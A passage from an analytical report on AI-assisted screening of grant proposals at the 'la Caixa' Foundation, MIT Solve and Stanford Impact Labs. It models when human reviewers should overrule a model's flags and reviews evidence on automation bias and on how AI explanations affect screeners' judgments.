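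In 2025 the Foundation removed 76 proposals that would each have gone to at least three experts, which saved about 228 full reviews. The flag reviewers made 244 brief checks, two for each of the 122 flags. Each removal therefore replaced three full reviews with about 3.2 brief checks, because the total includes checks on rescued proposals, which saved no full reviews.

The Foundation has not published how long a check takes. Suppose a full review takes three hours. If each check takes 20 minutes, the layer uses 81 hours of reviewers' time and saves 684. If reviewers become more careful and spend two hours on each check, it uses 488 hours, so checking every flag thoroughly would remove most of the benefit.

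Even with quick checks, the saving is modest compared with the whole programme. Sending all 714 proposals to three experts each would have taken 2,142 reviews, and the layer avoided about 11 percent of them. Screening lowered the average load for the programme's 284 experts that year from about 7.5 proposals to 6.7.

Recruiting more reviewers has reduced each expert's load more than the screening has. The number of experts rose from 201 in 2024 to 338 in 2026, while the number of proposals sent to them rose only from 535 to 721, so the average load fell from about 8.0 proposals to 6.4. Without the screening, the Foundation would have sent all 800 proposals to the 338 experts in 2026, and each would have read about 7.1. With the screening but only 201 experts, each would have read nearly 11.

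Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the Foundation, which pays its reviewers, wanted to improve the evaluation by reducing their workload. Saving money is not the main aim, and there is little to save because the entire selection process costs only about 3 percent of what the programme gives out. Bouzón-Arnáiz told Nature that good reviewers are hard to find and decline if the workload is too big, and that reviewers had complained about receiving immature proposals. Removing 76 weak proposals may be worth more than the hours it saves if it keeps experts willing to come back. The Foundation has published no figures on how many reviewers accept or decline.

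### The evaluators' case for a lottery

At a workshop after the 2022 trial, many of the flag reviewers doubted that the process was useful for a programme of this size, given how few proposals it removed. Some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that pass the initial screening, which they considered cheaper and fairer.

The Foundation replied that any reduction in immature proposals helps, because a check for reasonable doubt takes much less effort than a full review. It also saw the programme as a proof of concept for larger programmes, where the savings would be greater. It had discussed a lottery internally but decided against one because about 30 percent of proposals reaching peer review were still immature, and a draw would not guarantee that the winning proposals were outstanding.

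This is a strong objection to a lottery straight after screening. If 30 percent of the pool is immature, a random draw for 32 grants would give about ten to immature proposals. But the same figure supports the evaluators' complaint that the screening achieves little. It would mean that about 130 of the 430 proposals sent to full peer review in 2023 were immature. The Foundation removed 63 before review that year, so even if every removal was correct, the layer caught only about a third of the immature proposals.

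The Foundation also ruled out holding a lottery after peer review, because it considers the interviews essential. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite the 2020 round as evidence of how much the interviews matter. In that round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer review ranking and the interview panel's ranking.

The average move is close to what chance would produce. If a panel shuffled 12 proposals at random, the average move would be (12² − 1) / (3 × 12), or 3.97 places. The peer review ranking of the shortlisted proposals therefore barely predicted how the panel would rank them. These proposals all had high scores, so they were hard to put in order. The interviews may have brought out real differences that the written reviews missed, or the panels' rankings may have been just as noisy. The evaluators' argument for a lottery would be sound only in the second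 case, and the average move doesn't show which is true.

Despite hopes of exporting the method, there is little sign that it has spread within the "la Caixa" Foundation. The Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) for its health innovation programme counts all 449 proposals as eligible, so no model removed any. The corresponding *Results of the Call* for another call, which funds new healthcare interventions and pilot studies, lists 94 removals among 579 proposals, all for reasons of form.

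### MIT Solve checks only the doubtful cases

MIT Solve has staff review applications at a different point in the process. Its tool gives each application a "passing probability", an estimate of how likely it is to advance to the next round. The tool automatically passes applications with a high probability and fails those with a low one. It marks the rest "to review", and a staff member decides.

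| Model's result | "la Caixa" Foundation | MIT Solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly weak | Two experts check it, and either can rescue it | The tool rejects it |
| Doubtful | Full peer review | A member of staff decides |
| Clearly good | Full peer review | The tool passes it to the next stage |

The scale and the task also differ. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the programme received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken staff over 190 hours to screen. This is about four minutes per application, much less than a scientific review needs. The first round is mostly a check of whether applications meet fairly objective criteria. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* reports that in earlier tests AI was most reliable for this kind of question, such as whether a proposal contains the required elements.

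The tool cut screening time by half. Wagh and Hanna had found that AI help did not make people much faster at reviewing each application, so the saving must come mainly from applications that nobody at MIT Solve screens. If the doubtful applications took no longer to screen than the others, the tool decided roughly 1,450 applications without human review.

Staff rejected most of the applications marked "to review". MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* gives the share as 73 percent in health, 72 percent in learning, 65 percent in climate and 59 percent in economic prosperity. Only 3 percent of the "to review" group reached the semifinals, and fewer than 1 percent became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering stricter cut-offs, so that the tool would automatically reject more of the weaker applications.

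A stricter cut-off appears to have almost no effect on who wins, but staff considered between 27 and 41 percent of these doubtful applications worth a proper review and sent them on to the next round. The applications that staff passed had higher probabilities on average, so a small change would mostly affect those they would have rejected anyway. Still, each tightening of the cut-off moves some sound applications out of the group that people check.

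### What the audit of 80 decisions found

MIT Solve staff later reviewed 80 of the applications that the tool had automatically passed or failed, and they agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which is less harmful than failing one they would have passed.

In the other two disagreements, the tool had failed applications that staff would have passed. After looking again, staff decided that the tool had been right about one. The other was a mistake, although reviewers agreed that the application would not have reached the semifinals.

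The single wrong rejection is hard to interpret because MIT Solve does not report how many of the 80 were rejections. If 40 were, one in 40 of the tool's rejections was wrong, and 500 automatic rejections would include about a dozen mistakes. If only 20 were, the rate would be twice as high. With one error in so small a sample, the true rate could also be several times higher or lower. The overall agreement of 88 percent combines minor and serious errors, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a sound application.

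The tool's reasons were much less reliable than its decisions. When both the tool and staff had failed an application, staff considered at least one of the tool's stated reasons wrong in 53 percent of cases. Most of these errors concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. This measure is strict because one wrong reason counts against the whole list. If the tool gave three reasons each time and each was right 80 percent of the time, about half of the lists would contain an error. Staff judged 63 percent of the tool's longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

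Even so, the result makes the audit less reassuring. Rejecting a weak application can be correct even when the tool's reason is wrong, because the application has other faults. But if the tool rejects a sound application for the same wrong reason, the rejection is a mistake. This could easily happen to an idea that uses technology in an unfamiliar way, since the tool's reasons were most often wrong in that area.

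### What each design leaves unchecked

At MIT Solve, no person routinely sees the applications that the tool is most confident about rejecting. Staff spend their few hours on the doubtful cases, where a human decision is most likely to change the result. This is efficient, but it fails when the model is confident and wrong. The "la Caixa" models are likely to make confident mistakes with unusual language, and at MIT Solve only a later audit would catch them. The British network CRANE had the same gap in 2026.

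The "la Caixa" Foundation covers this gap by having people read the proposals that its models rate weakest. But once two flag reviewers agree with a flag, nobody looks at the proposal again, and the trial showed that both can be wrong about the same one. MIT Solve did recheck a sample of its automatic rejections, whereas the Foundation has reported no such audit of its live rounds.

*Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists public access to the screening algorithm among the Foundation's plans. Applicants could then rewrite a draft until the models no longer flagged it. More weak proposals may get past the models as a result, and the Foundation would waste three reviews on each one. Applicants with sound proposals in unusual language could also avoid a wrong flag this way, but their proposals would end up sounding like everyone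 else's.

### Reading everything at Stanford

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University funder of research on social problems, has tested using AI to rank proposals without letting it remove any. Each year it receives more than 70 letters of interest (short first proposals), and reviewers shortlist about 15. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* explains that several AI programs first analysed each proposal. Another then compared two proposals at a time, more than a thousand times, and a rating method from chess turned the results into a ranking.

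On more than 200 past applications, the AI ranking was about as good as the human reviewers at identifying the projects that eventually won funding. It took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In the 2025–26 round, the funder let its reviewers work as normal and showed the AI reports to the main decision-makers shortly before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced some borderline decisions and included points the reviewers had missed.

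These results are only partly comparable with those of the other two organisations, because there were no flags to confirm or overrule. In the test on past applications, human reviewers had drawn up the original shortlists, so a proposal they wrongly left out could not have won, and the test could not credit the AI for picking it. The AI chose somewhat different shortlists, and an early analysis suggested that this might affect some fields or methods more than others. Stanford Impact Labs could not tell whether the differences reflected bias or better judgement, and it still has people review every proposal.

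## When a flag should be overruled

Flag reviewers at "la Caixa" rescue a proposal if they have a reasonable doubt about its flag. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues do not say how much doubt is reasonable, but a funder can work out a figure by comparing the harm of upholding a wrong flag with the harm of overruling a correct one.

### How small a chance is enough

Let p be the chance that a flagged proposal would win funding after full peer review. Let L be the loss from removing a proposal that would have won, and c the cost of a full review by all its experts. Confirming the flag saves c but carries an expected loss of p × L. The flag reviewer should therefore rescue the proposal when p × L is greater than c, which is the same as:

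p > c / L

If L is fifty times c, a 2 percent chance of success is enough to justify overruling the flag, so even a reviewer who is 97 percent sure that a proposal will fail should overrule it. This test is far less strict than the one experts are used to, which is whether a proposal is good enough to win.

In 2025 the "la Caixa" Foundation funded 34 of the 638 proposals that went to full peer review, or 5.3 percent. At a 2 percent threshold, a flag justifies removing a proposal only if its chance of funding is less than about two-fifths of that average. Flagged proposals probably meet this condition, since only one of the 116 that all three models flagged in the 2022 trial won funding, or 0.9 percent. But with a single winner, the true rate could be from almost zero to nearly 5 percent.

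If 0.9 percent is about right, reviewers should normally confirm a flag, but overrule it when they think the proposal has more than twice the chance of a typical flagged one. This comparison is easier than an absolute estimate, since nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance by reading a proposal.

None of the 65 proposals that reviewers rescued in 2022 and 2023 won funding, but that doesn't prove they rescued too many. If each had a 2 percent chance, the probability of no winners would still be 27 percent (0.98 to the power of 65).

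The formula counts only future winners, but a sound proposal that would have lost also deserves a review, and a funder can add the value of that review to the calculation. Suppose the funder values it at half of c, and a flag reviewer estimates a 40 percent chance that the proposal is sound but would not win. The expected loss from removing the proposal then rises by 0.2c, and the threshold for p falls from 2 to 1.6 percent.

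### Who decides what a lost project is worth

The ratio of L to c is the number of full reviews a funder would pay for to save one winner. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give no ratio, so each flag reviewer has to choose one. A reviewer who sets it at 10 will rescue a proposal only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of being a winner, while one who sets it at 100 will accept a 1 percent chance.

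The Foundation's figures give a rough estimate of c. Its selection process costs about 3 percent of the funding it gives out, so it would have cost about €800,000 in 2025. That is about €1,250 for each of the 638 reviewed proposals, though c is probably a little lower because the total also pays for interviews. With a ratio of fifty, L is about €62,500.

When a funder wrongly removes a future winner, it still spends the money on the next proposal in the ranking. L is therefore the difference in value between the two projects, plus any harm to the applicant and the funder's reputation, and it can be much smaller than the average award of about €782,000. Leaving that harm aside, a ratio of fifty implies that the lost project would have been worth more than its replacement by about 8 percent of an award. If L were the whole award, the threshold would be 0.16 percent, and the Foundation could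 hardly justify removing any proposals.

For a conventional proposal, 8 percent may even be generous, because peer reviewers can barely rank the best proposals and the runner-up is often just as good. An unusual proposal is harder to replace, because the runner-up will usually be more conventional. A funder could reasonably set a higher L, and so a lower threshold, for proposals unlike any it has funded.

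Data can't settle these values, so the funder's board should choose the ratio and publish it. Flag reviewers can then concentrate on estimating p, which is their area of expertise. If the board doesn't choose, the model's developers partly make the choice when they decide how confident the model must be before it flags a proposal. Applicants bear much of the loss and have no say in either decision.

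### When rescues are limited

A funder that wants to guarantee a saving might cap the number of rescues. The threshold c/L no longer applies under a cap, because each rescue uses up a chance to rescue a later proposal. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse this problem for caseworkers who allocate scarce housing to homeless families and can depart from the standard rule only a fixed number of times. They prove that a caseworker should use an exception only if the gain exceeds the expected value of keeping it for later.

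Suppose a flag reviewer has one rescue left and two proposals to read, and L is fifty times c. The first proposal has a 3 percent chance of winning, so rescuing it brings a net gain of 0.5c (0.03 × 50c, minus c). The second, still unread, has a 90 percent chance of being hopeless and a 10 percent chance of being a hidden gem. A hidden gem has a 20 percent chance of winning, so rescuing it would bring a net gain of 9c. Saving the rescue for the second proposal is therefore worth 0.9c on average, so the reviewer should confirm the flag on the first, even though that proposal clears the 2 percent threshold.

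Pokharel and colleagues show that patience in making exceptions helps most when a few cases bring very large gains and the rest bring little, which is probably true of rescuing grant proposals. Caseworkers may not be so patient in practice. In records from St. Louis, they made the most exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain this. A funder can avoid the problem by not capping overrides, or by having reviewers read all their flagged proposals before deciding on any.

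### How many reviewers should have to agree

Suppose each flag reviewer recognises a sound proposal 70 percent of the time, mistakenly rescues a weak one 20 percent of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The voting rule then has a large effect:

| Rule | Sound proposals lost | Weak proposals sent on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, either can rescue | 9% | 36% |
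| Two reviewers, both must favour rescue | 51% | 4% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 22% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any can rescue | 3% | 49% |

Under the either-reviewer rule, the funder loses a sound proposal only if both reviewers miss it, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Requiring both reviewers to favour a rescue raises the loss to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), which is worse than the 30% lost with one reviewer. However, the either-reviewer rule also sends on 36% of weak proposals (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), because either reviewer can mistake a weak proposal for a sound one.

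The threshold formula shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose that 20 of 100 flagged proposals are sound and that one in ten of the sound ones would win funding. The two reviewers will disagree about 34 proposals, of which about eight are sound. A proposal with a split vote therefore has about a 2.5 percent chance of winning, just above the 2 percent threshold, so one vote should be enough to rescue it. When both reviewers favour removal, the chance is 0.3 percent. A funder that valued a winner at 20 reviews would have a threshold of 5 percent and should require both votes to rescue a proposal.

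All these figures assume that the reviewers miss different proposals. If they share blind spots, a second reviewer helps less. With a miss rate m and a correlation r between the two reviewers' errors, the chance that both miss a sound proposal is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

When m is 30 percent, a correlation of 0.5 raises the loss under the either-reviewer rule from 9 to 19.5 percent. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the loss is 30 percent. A correlation of 0.5 among mistakes on weak proposals would cut the share sent on from 36 to 28 percent. That would save some reviews but would not recover any of the lost applicants.

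Both reviewers of a proposal at "la Caixa" have served on the programme's committees, so they are likely to share blind spots. They also see the same flag, which may push them the same way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. In the 2022 trial, both reviewers missed the only flagged proposal that won funding. If each reviewer had a 30 percent miss rate and their errors were independent, this would happen 9 percent of the time. A single case is only weak evidence that the reviewers' errors are correlated.

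A shared blind spot also changes which proposals the funder loses. Suppose four-fifths of wrongly flagged proposals use conventional language and each reviewer misses 20 percent of them, while the remaining fifth use unusual language and each reviewer misses 70 percent. The average miss rate is still 30 percent. With one reviewer, slightly under half of the lost proposals use unusual language. With two reviewers and the either-reviewer rule, total losses fall from 30 to 13 percent, but three-quarters of the lost proposals use unusual language. A second reviewer with a different background would save more of these proposals than another veteran of the same committee.

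### Managers and judges who overruled too often

The 70 and 20 percent in these calculations are assumptions. Nobody has published such rates for flag reviewers, so the best evidence on how well people overrule a model comes from other fields, and some of it is discouraging.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they preferred. The median worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, and workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired before.

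Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers, who together had made 91,000 hires, by how often they hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. A manager one standard deviation above the average in such exceptions hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Among workers whose output the firms had measured, there was no sign that these hires were more productive while they stayed. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

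Some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones turned down offers, which the data did not record. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red one. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

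Bail judges did little better on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges overruled 12 percent of an algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain one.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient rather than less skilled. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers inferred it from the cases of judges who release almost everyone. This works because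 the court assigns cases more or less at random.

The judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their exceptions at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on what sets the successful judges apart as only suggestive, because there were few judges.

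The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar years of experience. A funder therefore can't identify its best flag reviewers by how often they overrule flags or by their years of experience.

### Child-protection workers who caught wrong scores

A more encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-abuse hotline staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a computer fault caused the system to miscalculate part of the data, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones for 11,802 calls.

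When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of the calls whose true score was higher, but to only about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' findings support these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly corrected for these errors only at the top of the scale, where investigation was the default and a supervisor had to approve any exception. They investigated 66 percent of all calls scored in that range, and 57 percent of the calls scored there by mistake.

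Investigating a hotline call with a low score is much like rescuing a flagged proposal, because both send a case that the model rates as unimportant to someone who will examine it properly. Hotline staff made this kind of correction best. But the errors came from a fault in the data, and staff could look up the correct records. A flagging model that misjudges unusual language is working as designed, and reviewers have no correct score to look up, so they have to find the mistake by understanding the science.

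Two randomised trials have since tested risk scores in child protection while leaving decisions to people. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams of social workers consult a score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, and the children concerned had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

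Both trials show that a score can help people who remain free to ignore it. Neither directly tested whether those people do better than the algorithm alone, because the algorithm did not decide cases for any group of families. The most relevant result for a funder is therefore a statistical estimate by Grimon and Mills, who concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have.

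### What good overrides have in common

In every one of these studies, people knew things that the model did not, but this was not always enough:

| Who overruled | What they could also use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring managers | Interviews and CVs | Hires left sooner |
| Most bail judges | Details of the charge, address, officers' notes | More misconduct than under the algorithm |
| The best tenth of judges | The same report | Less misconduct than under the algorithm |
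| Hotline staff | The call itself and the correct records | Caught many scores that were too low |
| Social work teams | The current allegation and a group discussion | Probably better than the algorithm alone |

The extra information has to be relevant to the outcome. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the score already summarised the family's history, and notes from the teams suggest this freed the teams to discuss what had changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

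A flag reviewer has less of an advantage, since the model has read nearly the whole proposal. But a reviewer can look at the figures, which the "la Caixa" models ignore, and may know of a recent result that makes an odd-looking idea plausible. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to skilled work, and cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information beyond CVs and other measurable data. Specific evidence, such as a figure or a recent result, is a better reason to rescue a proposal than a general feeling that it deserves a chance.

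Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the first. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits every time than by making exceptions for particular defendants. The better judges beat their imitation because their exceptions improved their decisions.

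People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers rarely worked with the people they hired, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on how those hires performed. Flag reviewers get even less feedback, because a proposal they remove normally produces no result.

A few memorable cases are a poor substitute for regular feedback. When a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges began detaining more low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not fall. Flag reviewers who hear only about the two winners they missed in 2022 might react similarly and overrule the flag on any proposal that resembles those two.

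People don't reliably step in where the model is weakest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations. If flag reviewers behave the same way, they will overrule flags on borderline proposals but uphold the most mistaken flags.

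### Discretion that can only rescue

The failures of managers and judges are less worrying for a funder than they first appear, because flag reviewers can only rescue proposals. A rescued proposal takes no other proposal's place in full peer review, and specialists can still reject it there. By contrast, a manager who hires a yellow applicant leaves out a green one, and in the comparison of bail judges at a fixed release rate, every risky defendant a judge releases takes the place of a safer one.

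In the earlier example of 100 proposals, six of the 30 flags are wrong and 54 of the 70 unflagged proposals are sound. If the flag reviewers have no skill and rescue seven flagged proposals at random, they save 1.4 sound proposals on average, and the funder pays for seven extra reviews. If they also had to remove seven unflagged proposals at random to keep the workload constant, they would lose an average of 5.4 sound proposals to save 1.4.

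Under one-way discretion, poor judgement therefore wastes reviews but doesn't remove any sound proposal that the model would have let through. This is a good reason not to let flag reviewers remove unflagged proposals, however weak those look. It also means the studies of hiring and bail don't justify restricting rescues. They show that people often choose their exceptions badly, but in grant screening the loss from a bad choice is only c.

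The burden on experts can grow if rescues become very common, since tired experts write worse reviews and good ones may decline to take part. A rescued proposal can also take one of the fixed number of interview places, though only one of the 35 rescued in 2023 reached an interview. One-way discretion can still be unfair. If flag reviewers mostly rescue proposals that sound like their own work, applicants from other fields get fewer second chances, even though the reviewers leave nobody worse off than the model did.

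One-way discretion also doesn't prove that reviewing flags is worth the reviewers' time. If reviewers choose no better than chance, the funder could rescue the same number of flagged proposals by lottery and spare them the reading. To justify the review, the proposals they rescue must include a larger share of sound ones than the proposals whose flags they confirm. The 2022 trial had too few winners among the flagged proposals to show whether this was the case.

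A European funder would find it hard to do without human reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. They conclude that flag reviewers need full autonomy to accept or revoke a flag. They also want reviewers to report if they have to revoke flags on a disproportionate number of proposals, since the funder should then correct the model rather than rely on reviewers to keep correcting its mistakes.

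## What reviewers are shown and how it sways them

A reviewer of flagged proposals at "la Caixa" knows before reading each one that the models rated it as weak. In experiments, radiologists, grant reviewers and contest screeners shifted their judgments towards an earlier verdict, often even when it was wrong. The size of the shift depends partly on what else they see.

### How a flag changes the reading

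Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In their studies of professional pilots, which Longterm Wiki summarises, Mosier and Skitka distinguish two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who reads only flagged proposals risks making commission errors by confirming wrong flags.

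Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much suggestions attributed to an AI system can sway experts. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of such suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and even the most experienced only 45 percent.

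Simpler tasks show the same pattern. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online attempted seven logic puzzles, some with access to a chatbot. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, half of the chatbot's answers were deliberately wrong, and people followed the wrong ones 80 percent of the time. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer, so some of these people would have failed anyway. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, which is more worrying for a funder.

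Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that automation bias depends on professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an answer. Verification is a problem for flag review, because nobody can confirm in twenty minutes that a three-year research project has no chance of success.

A flag can also act as an anchor, a first verdict from which people adjust too little. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), by Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, tested how 369 grant reviewers responded to other people's verdicts on 97 projects in two real funding competitions. After reviewers had scored a project, the researchers showed them scores that were higher or lower than their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A flag is always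 a negative verdict, and reviewers see it before they have formed an opinion to defend.

Reviewers of flagged proposals also know that most of them are weak. Expecting less of these proposals is reasonable, but people who rarely find what they are looking for also become worse at spotting it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. In that setting, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

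Sound proposals make up 20 percent of flagged ones in the invented example, which is not that rare, so the effect on flag reviewers is probably smaller. Reading an argument also differs from searching an image, and nobody seems to have tested this effect on grant reviewers.

A fourth problem arises because the model and the reviewer read the same text. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes MIT research on when an AI assistant makes the people it helps less accurate. One reason, according to *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026), is that people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

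Suppose a flagged proposal has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and a reviewer notices odd vocabulary that is twice as common in weak proposals as in sound ones. If that vocabulary triggered the flag, the 20 percent already accounts for it. A reviewer who counts it again halves the odds from 1:4 to 1:8, lowering the chance to 11 percent. If one sound proposal in ten would win funding, the estimated chance of a win falls from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. With a rescue threshold of 2 percent, this double counting turns a borderline rescue into a removal.

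### The MIT Solve experiment

The closest test of these effects in proposal screening took place at MIT Solve in 2024, before the programme introduced its live tool. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 people screen 48 entries, chosen at random from the 531 submitted to a contest on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each.

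Each person worked in two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons. The recommendations came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which received examples of MIT Solve's past decisions and assessed each entry on five criteria, writing about 200 words on each. Three criteria were objective, such as whether the project had at least a prototype. The other two were subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time, which is nearly the question that flag reviewers answer.

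GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries, using a cut-off that Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

| Screeners' decisions | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed when GPT-4 recommended it | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Passed when GPT-4 failed the entry on objective criteria | 41% | about 20% | about 20% |
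| Passed when GPT-4 failed it on subjective criteria | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Across both AI conditions, screeners failed entries 9 percentage points more often than without AI. Adding written reasons to the AI's recommendation made no difference on objective criteria, which a screener can check in the application, for example by looking for a prototype. On subjective criteria, screeners agreed with a recommendation to fail an entry 11.5 percentage points more often when it came with written reasons.

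Without AI, the screeners agreed with GPT-4 on 54 percent of decisions. Given how often each passed entries, chance would produce about 47 percent agreement (0.68 × 0.42 + 0.32 × 0.58). The screeners and the model therefore judged the entries quite differently, yet just seeing the model's recommendation raised agreement to 73 percent. Seeing it did not change how long people spent on a decision, though the countdown left them little time to vary.

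The MIT Solve affiliates followed the AI's recommendations to fail a proposal about as often as the students did. In the Foster School of Business article *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, but that this usually led them to agree.

### Did the screeners decide better?

More agreement with the model is good if the model is right. To test whether it was, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with experts' in-depth assessments of the entries. The reported results differ somewhat between versions of the study. The 2024 paper found that screeners who saw only the model's recommendation chose better entries than either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that both AI groups did better than people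 alone, with no extra gain from the written reasons. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the latest version again found an improvement only with the recommendation alone. In all three versions, adding written reasons did not improve decisions more than the recommendation did by itself.

The reasons also changed which mistakes screeners made. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* explains that the latest version uses four experts' verdicts as its benchmark. By that standard, the reasons led screeners to pass fewer weak entries but reject substantially more of those the experts wanted to advance.

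In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said that when GPT-4 wrongly recommended failing a good entry, screeners who saw only the recommendation overruled it about 80 percent of the time. Screeners who also saw the written reasons overruled it 40 percent of the time.

Screeners who saw only GPT-4's recommendation passed about 40 percent of all the entries it recommended failing, but 80 percent of those it was wrong about, so they could evidently distinguish its wrong recommendations from its right ones. Screeners who also saw its reasons passed about 35 percent of the entries it recommended failing and 40 percent of those it was wrong about, so they had lost nearly all of that ability.

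When either of two reviewers can overrule a flag, a sound proposal is lost only if both miss the model's mistake. If each reviewer recognised 80 percent of wrong flags and their errors were independent, they would lose 4 percent of wrongly flagged proposals (0.2 × 0.2). If an explanation meant to help them lowered that rate to 40 percent, they would lose 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). The explanation could therefore do far more damage than dropping the second reviewer, which would raise the loss to 20 percent.

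Ayoubi's figures are round numbers from a podcast, and he did not say how many entries GPT-4 wrongly failed. GPT-4 failed only 28 entries in total, so the number of wrong failures may be small, and a few persuasive texts could account for much of the gap. The evidence on unconventional entries is even weaker. Lane and colleagues wrote in 2025 only that the reasons "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". This possibility is worth taking seriously because a funder fears the same error with unusual language, but the experiment had too few entries to settle it.

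The setting also differs from scientific review because the screeners had two and a half minutes and most were not experts. GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also write more convincing reasons for those it made, so funders can't assume that upgrading the model solves the problem.

### Why reasons don't lead to more checking

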